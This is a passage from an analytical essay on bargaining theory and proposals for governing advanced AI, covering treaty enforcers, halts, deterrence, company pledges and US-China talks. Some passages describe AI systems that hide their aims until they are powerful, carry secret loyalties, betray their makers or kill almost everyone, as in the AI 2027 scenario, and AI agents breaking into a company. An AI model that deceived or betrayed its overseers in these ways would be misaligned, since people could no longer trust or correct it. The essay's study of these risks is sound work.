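Next year B could expect 0.7 × 72 = 50.4 from a war, so it won't settle for less than that. That leaves A at most 39.6 of the later benefits. Even if B gives A all of the first year's benefits, A gets only 49.6 in total, so it attacks now. Both blocs would do better with the 60–40 split, but nobody can make B honour it once B is stronger.

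In general, let *M*ᴀ and *M*ʙ be what each side can expect from fighting now, *M*ʙ′ what B can expect from fighting next period (in today's terms), and *V* the total to be shared. The most B can credibly offer is *V* − *M*ʙ′. A fights if *M*ᴀ is larger than this, which we can rearrange as

*M*ʙ′ − *M*ʙ > *V* − (*M*ᴀ + *M*ʙ).

The left side is B's gain in power, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war. In the example, the gain is 50.4 − 24 = 26.4, which is more than the surplus of 100 − 80 = 20.

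For patient sides that bargain over many periods, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20%, A attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys only 5%, a fall of just over 5 points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

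Powell thinks commitment problems can explain long wars better than mistaken optimism does. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. He also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted. Openness about capabilities can correct a rival's false hopes, but it can't make a promise believable. Openness might even show a declining bloc that it has to attack soon.

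Blocs that can't divide control could hold a lottery for it, but Powell sees the same obstacle there. Whoever loses the draw can still fight afterwards, so the lottery works only if something stops them.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that this theory explains why A starts the war, but not how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one side. An attack on B's data centres might delay B by a year and leave A with the same fear as before. A might then conclude that it needs permanent control over B, so a war that began in self-defence could end in dictatorship.

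### Why AI makes this harder

The condition depends on how far power can shift before the sides can bargain again. When fighting destroys 20%, a sudden 40-point shift leads to war. If the same shift happens in four 10-point steps and the blocs renegotiate after each, every step stays below the 25-point limit, and B can compensate A a little at a time. An intelligence explosion could shift power much further than that between negotiations.

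A bloc could also make this progress in secret. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts usually come from decisions to arm, for example by building nuclear weapons. If rivals can see a weapons programme starting, they may deter it by threatening to attack. If they can't, they may attack a programme that doesn't exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

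We can extend Powell's condition to secret projects. If A thinks there is a probability *h* that B has one, A attacks when *h*Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If the project would shift power by 50 points (Δ = 0.5) and an attack would destroy 5% (*d* = 0.05), A would attack even if it thought the probability was only 11%. Attacks made at that probability would be mistaken about eight times in nine.

Fighting may destroy as little as 5% of what is at stake in some kinds of AI conflict. A cyberattack that disables a rival's computers could leave its cities and most of its economy intact, which would make attacking more tempting. Striking first could also bring a large advantage. Powell shows that deciding not to strike has the same effect as a shift in power, because it lets the other side strike first. If a bloc would win 60% of the time by attacking and 40% of the time after being attacked, patient blocs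 can't rely on peace if fighting destroys less than about 17% of what is at stake.

Concessions can shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, which gave a military advantage to whoever held them. Small concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance only slightly, but a concession that shifts it a lot, such as a mountain pass, can. A bloc that gives up some of its chips may cause a similarly large shift if the transfer lets its rival automate AI research.

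A country's decision-makers may also have different interests from the country as a whole. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the prize and a country has a 70% chance of winning. The country should then accept any settlement worth more than 56% of the prize. But its ruling faction keeps 90% of the country's share while in office and only 10% if it loses office, and its chance of staying in office is 50% under a settlement and 90% after a victory. In Powell's model, the faction would then refuse any settlement worth less than about 92% of the prize. The rival can expect 24% from fighting, so it will offer no more than 76%, which is less than the faction will accept.

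Automated forces would also make an agreement easier to break, because a president would no longer need the help of officers, officials and engineers who might refuse, or warn the world.

Slower progress would give negotiators more time to adjust the terms, and visible progress would reduce attacks based on false suspicion. Shared control of computing hardware could limit how much anyone gains by cheating. For example, members could spread data centres across several countries and require keys from all of them to run the largest jobs. If one host seized the chips on its territory, it might not gain enough power for the others to fear. Chips that stopped working when seized would reduce the gain further. But better algorithms could let a bloc do much more with the chips it already has, and such an advance would be much harder to see than a data centre.

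### Promises from people who control enforcement

*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) examines a similar problem inside countries. Parties to an ordinary contract rely on a court to enforce it, but a ruler who controls the courts and police has nobody above him to enforce his promises. This undermines a political version of the Coase theorem, which would hold that powerful people choose efficient policies because those who gain can pay those who lose.

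Suppose a ruler takes 30 of the 60 units his citizens produce. If he gave up power, they would work and invest more and produce 100. They could pay him 50 to leave and keep 50, so both sides would gain 20. But if they pay first, he can keep both the money and his power, and if he leaves first, they can refuse to pay. Paying in instalments doesn't help once he has lost the means to punish a missed payment.

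*The Political Coase Theorem* tested the role of commitment in a laboratory experiment. Groups generally achieved better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when their ability to commit was unequal or committing required them to redistribute political power. The result supports Acemoglu's explanation, but in a laboratory an experimenter enforces commitments, and the main difficulty in politics is finding an equivalent enforcer.

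A guaranteed floor for people outside the blocs is especially vulnerable, because the blocs would be promising to look after people whose leverage may soon disappear. Like A, these people can demand more now than they will be able to later, so they would be unwise to give up their remaining power in return for a promise of generous payments.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because of a similar problem. The threat of revolution could fade, so poor people had little reason to trust a promise of future redistribution. The vote gave them a more lasting source of power. Powell finds the same mechanism in their account of political transitions and his own account of war.

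People could use their leverage now to obtain seats on governing bodies, shares in computing hardware, or vetoes over military systems. These would be safer than a promised income if the rulers still needed the people's consent. But a seat on a board gives little protection if the AI systems will still obey the chairman after he dismisses the board.

### When a coalition turns on its own members

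A coalition that can stop a dictator may also be able to seize power for itself. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group whose members have different amounts of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel everyone else. The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member prefers a small coalition, provided that member won't be expelled next. Members can't make binding promises not to expel each other.

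| Power of each member | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | The stronger member expels the weaker |
| 3, 4 and 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5 and 10 | The three weaker members expel the strongest |
| 3, 4 and 8 | The strongest member expels the other two |

If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker member can foresee this, so it refuses to take part, and all three stay in the coalition.

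When a front-runner with a power of 10 is added, the other three form a coalition against dictatorship. They have a combined power of 12 and can safely unite because they will still need one another afterwards. None of them would do better by joining the front-runner, who could later expel any single partner.

The coalition's stability then depends on who gets the front-runner's resources. If the members divide its 10 units equally, none is stronger than the other two together, and the coalition stays stable. If the member with 5 takes over the front-runner's AI system and all of its power, that member has 15 against the others' 7 and can rule alone. A coalition that wants to prevent dictatorship should therefore agree on who gets a defeated rival's computers before it acts.

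A stricter voting rule can make a coalition less secure, because it can protect the smaller group that would remain after an expulsion. Suppose three members have power 3, 4 and 5. If expulsion requires more than 60% of the power instead of more than half, the members with 4 and 5 can safely expel the member with 3. They have 75% of the power between them, and afterwards neither can expel the other, because the stronger one has only 56% of their combined power. In this example, a threshold of 75% or more would protect all three.

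In the Soviet Union in the 1920s, for example, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev allied with Stalin to keep Leon Trotsky from power. Stalin then defeated them with Nikolai Bukharin's help, turned on Bukharin, and eventually had all four men killed.

The model leaves out loyalty, reputation and the costs of expelling a member, and it assumes that everyone knows how powerful each member is. An AI advance could make members' estimates of each other's power wrong overnight. Members also need protection before they hand over their own means of defence. A coalition whose members keep separate forces and computing power may be less efficient than one with a joint system, but it is harder for one member to take over.

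Even a coalition that never expels anyone could dominate people who were never members. Members who feel safe from one another may have little reason to keep a promise to outsiders.

### Armed peace

If nobody can make binding promises, the sides might still keep the peace by renegotiating under the threat of war, but they have to keep paying for the arms behind the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Powell shows that patient states can prefer war when it would cost them less than continuing to defend themselves.

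*International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) studies when armed peace lasts. In its model, two countries arm and then choose between fighting and settling. War may destroy resources and stops trade, but the winner no longer has to arm. A settlement avoids these losses, but the countries have to negotiate again in the next period. In a single period, both always have a reason to settle, but over a longer time the saving on arms can make war attractive.

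In a simplified example, two equal countries have 100 units of resources between them in each of two years. If they settle, each spends 20 on arms every year and has 30 left to use. If they go to war in the first year, they have already bought that year's arms. Each has an even chance of winning, and the war permanently destroys a fifth of the resources. A country that fights can therefore expect 24 units in the first year and 40 in the second.

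| Conditions | Value of settling | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| The second year counts as much as the first | 60 | 64 |
| The second year counts half as much | 45 | 44 |
| Both years count equally, and trade adds 10% to peace | 66 | 64 |
| Both years count equally, and war destroys 40% | 60 | 48 |

Patience makes peace harder here, although it helped Weingast's citizens refuse the ruler's bribes. A victory removes the rival for good, and a patient country cares more about the savings that follow. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite experimental evidence for this effect. The effect is worrying for AI because a ruler who expected to live for thousands of years might place an enormous value on never having to bargain again.

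In the full model, peace is stable without any gains from trade if war is destructive enough. If war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can still keep the peace. Those gains are larger when the countries make more distinct goods. When resources are also fairly evenly divided, the countries may stop arming.

If trade offers little, armed peace is stable only when resources are quite unevenly divided. Similar countries compete harder and spend more on arms, so each would save more by eliminating the other. A much smaller country can't afford many weapons, so its larger neighbour has less to gain by eliminating it. Peace between two AI blocs with nearly equal resources may therefore be less stable than it looks.

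AI could weaken both supports for peace, because blocs that can make nearly everything themselves would need less trade, and a precise attack might destroy less. A coalition could try to preserve some mutual dependence by having each member make parts that the others can't easily replace. The model also concerns only whether the countries fight, and two dictators could keep a stable peace while oppressing everyone under them.

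### AI systems that enforce treaties

An AI system might be the outside enforcer that Acemoglu's rulers lack. Two blocs could jointly build a system that carries out their agreement and ignores later orders from either side to break it. Two existing AI systems could also each change their goals to the same compromise, in a way both can check, or together build a successor with those goals and give it their resources. Royal families once tried something similar by arranging marriages so that a single heir would inherit both sides' claims, though they had much less control over what the heir would want.

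*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes such a system. In one ending, an American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 design a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce the treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only Consensus-1, while inspectors from both sides watch.

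The same treaty could have very different results depending on whom the negotiating systems serve. In one ending of the scenario, Safer-4 does what its American overseers want, but DeepCent-2 has its own goals and betrays China in the negotiations. In the other, neither country's AI is loyal to its makers, and the Consensus-1 that the two AIs build eventually kills almost everyone. In a later variant by another writer, both systems faithfully serve their governments, and their joint successor takes both governments' aims into account.

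Supporters can argue that enforcement becomes fairly easy once developers know how to build superintelligence that reliably does what they intend. But each bloc would also have to prove that its system does this to a rival that suspects it of cheating. An American laboratory might have excellent reasons to trust its system but be unable to share them with China without revealing military secrets.

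The blocs would have to verify that the system's goals match the treaty. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, because a system with hidden aims might behave well until it had enough power. One side's engineers could also build in a secret loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Joint development would let both sides watch the training, but they might not know how to find such a loyalty in the system's billions of numerical settings.

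They would also have to know that the approved system is the one running on every important machine, and that no one has an unapproved system elsewhere. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than copied software. As algorithms improve, a smaller hidden facility might be enough to build a dangerous rival. The enforcer would then need either very intrusive surveillance or enough of an advantage to defeat a system it hadn't detected.

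Handing over power to the enforcer creates a commitment problem. If one side transfers its forces first, the other can attack before completing its own transfer. Powell's condition suggests that both sides should transfer control in matching steps, each too small to make an attack worthwhile. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, no step should reduce either side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. This is hard to arrange if nobody knows which step will give the joint system, or one of its makers, a decisive advantage.

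Even an honest enforcer may have to enforce a badly written treaty. The treaty might define prohibited AI research so broadly that it bans useful medicine, or fail to cover a weapon that nobody foresaw. Allowing later changes would let the parties fix such mistakes, but it would expose weaker parties to the same risk as a renewable agreement. Without changes, the system may enforce a mistake for centuries. An enforcer that nobody can overrule also comes close to the lasting, unchecked control that the coalition wanted to prevent, even if no person is in charge.

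Both sides could instead use a more limited AI, which they would test together, to inspect a laboratory's code and report only whether the laboratory had broken the agreement. They would then delete the AI and everything it had learned. People would still have to decide what to do about a violation, so they would need to keep enough power to act on the report. They would also have to trust the AI's answer, but a mistake would do less damage than one made by a system that controlled their armies.

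## Proposals for advanced AI and how they meet the conditions

Several proposals for governing advanced AI already exist, and in 2026 companies and governments began to make promises too. We can ask the same questions about each: who would be better off than under the default outcome, what the front-runner would get, what would happen to anyone who refused, why members would join, and what would keep them from leaving.

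### One system with bargained goals

In davidad's proposed consortium, rival companies and governments would build a single AI system and bargain over what it does. As Kolly and Segerie explain, AI models slightly below human ability would first help experts write a detailed mathematical model of the world. Each stakeholder would then state its wishes in the same formal language. Most wishes would be prohibitions, such as not killing or injuring people, because davidad's first aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Software would generate several plans and calculate how much each stakeholder would value them, and a bargaining solver would choose one. Members would also need a proof that the plan is very likely to comply with the prohibitions.

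The front-runner would give up its chance of sole control in return for influence in the bargaining. Davidad cautioned that this would work only if leaders believed that even winning the race was dangerous, but he was fairly optimistic that many already did.

The next table uses the three blocs to show how much depends on this belief. Each bloc values control in proportion to its share, and in each row, all three hold the belief listed.

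| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance with the consortium | A's minimum share | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 49% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 21% | 63% |

A bargaining solver can't determine who takes part in the bargaining. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or generations, and how much weight each would have. Davidad agrees that somebody has to settle this and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as candidates.

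Who counts as a separate party affects the terms. Under Nash's rule, the three blocs split the 21% surplus equally, and B ends up with about 32% of control. If B's government and its leading company instead count as separate parties and divide B's minimum share between them, the surplus is split four ways and B's side gets about 35%, even though it is no stronger than before.

Under the plan, companies that stayed out would face no penalty, while those that joined would give up a lot. Kolly and Segerie expect that the major companies would have to stop training larger models for at least a year. They also think that AI able to write the world model could already do AI research, so a member could use it to race instead. The finished system would run for limited periods, perhaps a week at a time, which would let members correct mistakes but also give them regular chances to leave.

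On davidad's fastest schedule, companies would commit by 2025, or 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would exist by 2029. The British research agency ARIA has since funded his work with $74 million over four years. The research may resolve some of the technical questions, but it doesn't give a front-runner a reason to wait.

### A project that the front-runner leads

Forethought's 2025 work on an international AGI project starts from a precedent that was much more favorable to the front-runner. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and owned a global network of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with about 61% of the vote. Important decisions also needed some support from other members. The founders signed an interim agreement and left the permanent terms for later so work could begin at once.

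MacAskill and Hadshar argued that Intelsat is a useful alternative to the usual models (the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN) because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. They see it as evidence that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

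A bloc's share of the votes isn't the same as its share of control, however. Suppose votes follow the shares from Nash's rule, so the three blocs have 47%, 32% and 21%.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|
| More than half | Any two blocs |
| Two-thirds | A with either partner |
| Three-quarters | A and B together |

Under a simple majority, A has no more power than C, despite having more than twice as many votes. Under a two-thirds rule, nothing can pass without A. Under a three-quarters rule, C's votes never affect the outcome. So each bloc should care at least as much about the voting rule as about its number of votes.

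Partners would join such a project for access to the AI and a share of the revenue. Some could also offer things the front-runner lacks. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

A country's refusal to join would be a more serious problem for an AI project than it was for Intelsat. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did Intelsat little harm, but a rival project to build superintelligence could start a race. An AI version of Intelsat would need to include China or have some way to limit what China builds.

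Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for getting a front-runner to give up control. Under its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. But the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations and make calls. A country with superintelligence might not need foreign partners or customers, so it would have less reason to accept such a cap once the interim agreement ran out.

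### A halt

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which includes Scher, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit far below what companies already use for their leading models, and monitor many smaller runs. They would also track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI.

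Suppose a halt keeps power spread out, which is worth 40 to everyone in the earlier example, and leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. Everyone then expects 38. This is much better than the default for B (30.5), C (21.5) and people with no chance of winning (8), but worse for A, which expects 44 from racing. A would sign only if it thought a race had more than about a 31% chance of catastrophe.

The draft agreement is meant to be temporary, so A also has to consider what happens afterwards. If the race resumes at a 5% risk, A can expect about 52 if it still has its lead, but only 38 if the three blocs are equal by then. The front-runner will therefore want a halt that freezes everyone's position, while its rivals will hope to catch up.

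Under the draft, if a country refused, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military force. Verification would be the main thing keeping members in, and it is easier because only a few factories can make the best chips. But each year, better training methods may triple what developers get from the same chips. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit would be as effective as one 243 times larger is today. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, if members can enforce it.

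States have also cheated on treaties covering more visible activities. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a weapons programme with about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence services learned its true size only from defectors. The draft acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not exist yet.

### Lowering the front-runner's default value

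If the front-runner rejects a halt because it expects to win, its rivals could try to make winning less likely. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wang, now at Meta, argued that major powers would sabotage any AI project that threatened their survival. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

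Multi-sovereign deterrence would build this threat into an institution. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing at a few remote sites and develop AI there. It could cut off members that broke the rules, first from the best models and eventually from computing power in general. Members would not need the organisation's approval to stop a project. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips, and states with suitable missiles could destroy a site as a last resort.

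If only 30% of the members are needed to trigger the off-switch, supporters of a dangerous project would need more than 70% on their side to keep it running. But any 30% could also halt a safe project to extract concessions.

The front-runner would lose its lead but receive a share of the jointly developed AI and some protection against attack. Populous countries with few chips could gain the most, because the organisation would gradually allocate computing partly by population and need.

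Other countries would start without the front-runner and then try to bring it in. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons and get on better with both superpowers than the superpowers do with each other, could form an open coalition. They would announce that some developments outside a shared framework, such as fully automated AI research, would threaten their security. They would respond to such developments with trade restrictions at first, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally missile strikes.

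The next table shows how such threats change default values. In the second row, sabotage stops half of A's victories and leaves power spread out instead. In the third, the conflict over sabotage also doubles the chance of catastrophe.

| | A | B | C | No chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original race | 44 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 8 |
| Sabotage stops half of A's victories | 32 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 14 |
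| The same, with catastrophe at 40% | 24 | 27.4 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Agreed halt | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

A would reject a halt worth 38 if it expected 44 from racing, but should accept the same halt if it expected only 32 from racing. By lowering this expected payoff, deterrence can make an agreement possible without offering the front-runner anything more.

The objection is that threats add danger. If A doesn't give way and B and C carry out their threats, they could end up worse off than if they had made none. With these numbers, B should make the threat only if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that A will agree to a halt. A could also respond with threats of its own, or hide its data centres and race faster.

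Supporters would keep the thresholds vague so that no government has to attack automatically. But a leader who doesn't know the thresholds may cross one by accident. Supporters also expect escalation to stay manageable, partly because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. That is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on data centres it considers essential to its survival. A full nuclear war could kill billions of people, mostly through famine.

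The best argument for announcing thresholds now is that frightened states will eventually make such threats anyway, when everyone has less time to think. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for early talks and clear warnings than for preparing bombing attacks.

### What the companies have promised

While these proposals had yet to be put into practice, AI companies were making commitments of their own. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its competitors did. It replaced that promise in February 2026 with a policy under which it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead.

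The three-bloc example shows why pausing alone is unattractive. If A paused and the others took over its chances of winning, A's expected value would fall from 44 to 8. Even if the pause somehow eliminated the risk of catastrophe, A would get only 10. Anthropic's decision therefore makes sense if it mainly wants to stay in the race. The decision also shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little, since Anthropic could withdraw this one as soon as keeping it seemed too burdensome.

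The idea of a joint slowdown soon returned in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

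Evaluators usually used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. (Apollo had an interest in the matter, since it later became one of OpenAI's evaluators.)

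Anthropic acted first, giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, employee-like access starting in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models work.

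METR is also allowed to tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can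 establish it independently.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because it doesn't give them the access employees have. He hopes this pilot will lead to the stronger version.

OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. As Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, the one-page document commits each company to four layers of oversight:

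- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty, and no government agency supervises it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that Trump created a federal "Super Intelligence Force" in October, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days.

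By early December, the accord had mainly produced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

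These measures could help with verification, because a rival is more likely to believe that a company has paused if METR's staff can see that it has. But so far the companies have promised to let others look at what they are doing, and have not agreed to slow down or share control. A company can sign and stay in the race, and would lose little beyond some public trust by refusing, which probably explains why so many signed.

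### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The accord covers only American companies, so it can't reassure an American government that is worried about China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from both sides, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence".

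This kind of channel could prevent a mistaken attack. In the earlier example, A should attack if it thinks the chance that B has a secret project is above about 11%. If a call from B lowered A's estimate from 15% to 10%, A should hold back. The channel works only if A believes what B tells it.

The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the important questions about a hotline are what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash might each require different people.

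UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that China's vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of talks in September, and that both sides confirmed a second for 27 November. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

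Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance. Each side would still gain from such a rule if the other kept it, because it reduces the danger that a software error starts a war. The front-runner would also give up very little, since it could keep developing AI as fast as before.

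The rivalry over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes the restriction as a new source of friction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both observations fit the front-runner's position, since a treaty might threaten its lead while talks don't.

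### Refusing restraint, or winning first

The American government's position also directly challenges the case for compromise. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that people have to be careful with it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that keeping the technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

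Reasonable arguments support this position. Slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits for billions of people. If governments can't verify compliance with a limit, the honest ones will obey it while the others gain on them. Officials could also use a global regulator to protect favoured companies or keep themselves in power.

Like A in the earlier example, a government should also reject most compromises if it is right to think that it will almost certainly win and that racing is nearly safe.

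Some American politicians don't share these estimates. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If voters or legislators came to agree with her, the front-runner's position could change even if the balance of power abroad did not.

Another group accepts that the race is dangerous but thinks a coalition of democracies should win it and then share the benefits. Amodei described such a strategy in a 2024 essay and called it an "entente". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, advance quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining opponents were better off joining than holding out.

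A coalition of allies has some advantages over a global treaty. Allies can inspect one another more easily than rivals can, and they don't have to wait for China's consent. A coalition with a long lead could also pause when AI begins to automate AI research, and use the time to make the systems doing that research safe. If the coalition kept its promises, governments that answer to voters would have more influence over the final terms.

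The United States has taken a few steps in this direction. In November 2026, it signed a declaration with nine partners to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The partners include Japan, India and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so this is not strictly a coalition of democracies. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed "small circles" around AI.

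The promise to share is the strategy's weak point. Suppose A and B join forces and offer C a share of control if it stops racing. If the agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5%, C should accept a guaranteed 14% share. But if C sees only an even chance that A and B will keep their word, they have to promise it 28%. If C thinks that chance is below 14%, no promise is large enough, and C will keep racing or try to sabotage them.

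A treaty with China also requires trust, as supporters can point out, since China could break its word. But countries that are still roughly equal can retaliate against a cheat, while a promise to share after victory is subject to the commitment problem.

The coalition could make its promise more believable by giving other countries votes or computing hardware before it wins. It would then be more like Intelsat, but it would have a smaller lead.

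### The proposals compared

The table includes the commitments made so far as well as the larger proposals. "Others" means everyone except the front-runner.

| Proposal | Who gains over the default | What the front-runner gets | What happens to those who refuse | What brings members in | What keeps them in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidad's consortium | Most people, if they count as stakeholders | Weight in the bargaining and a safer system | No penalty | Fear that even the winner faces catastrophe | Proofs and time limits, but no outside enforcer |
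| Intelsat-style project | Members, and others if it shares widely | Leadership and a large share of votes | They can build a rival project | Access to AI and revenue | Dependence on partners, which may fade |
| Draft agreement for a halt | Most people, if power stays spread out | Less danger, but it may lose its lead | Sanctions, sabotage and finally force | Fear of catastrophe, and pressure | Chip tracking and inspections |
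| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Others, if threats don't lead to war | A share of joint AI and protection from attack | Escalating pressure, up to missile strikes | A lower default value for the front-runner | Off-switches and the threat of force |
| Company pledges and the White House accord | The public, if evaluators catch dangers | It stays in the race | Some loss of public trust | Low cost and public pressure | Reputation and published reports |
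| US-China dialogue | Both countries, if it prevents mistakes | It keeps its lead | They lose a channel in a crisis | Fear of accidents | Continued usefulness to both sides |
| Winning first and sharing afterwards | Coalition members, and others if it keeps its word | Victory, shared with allies | They risk living under the winners' terms | Protection and access to AI | The winners' goodwill, unless they share power early |
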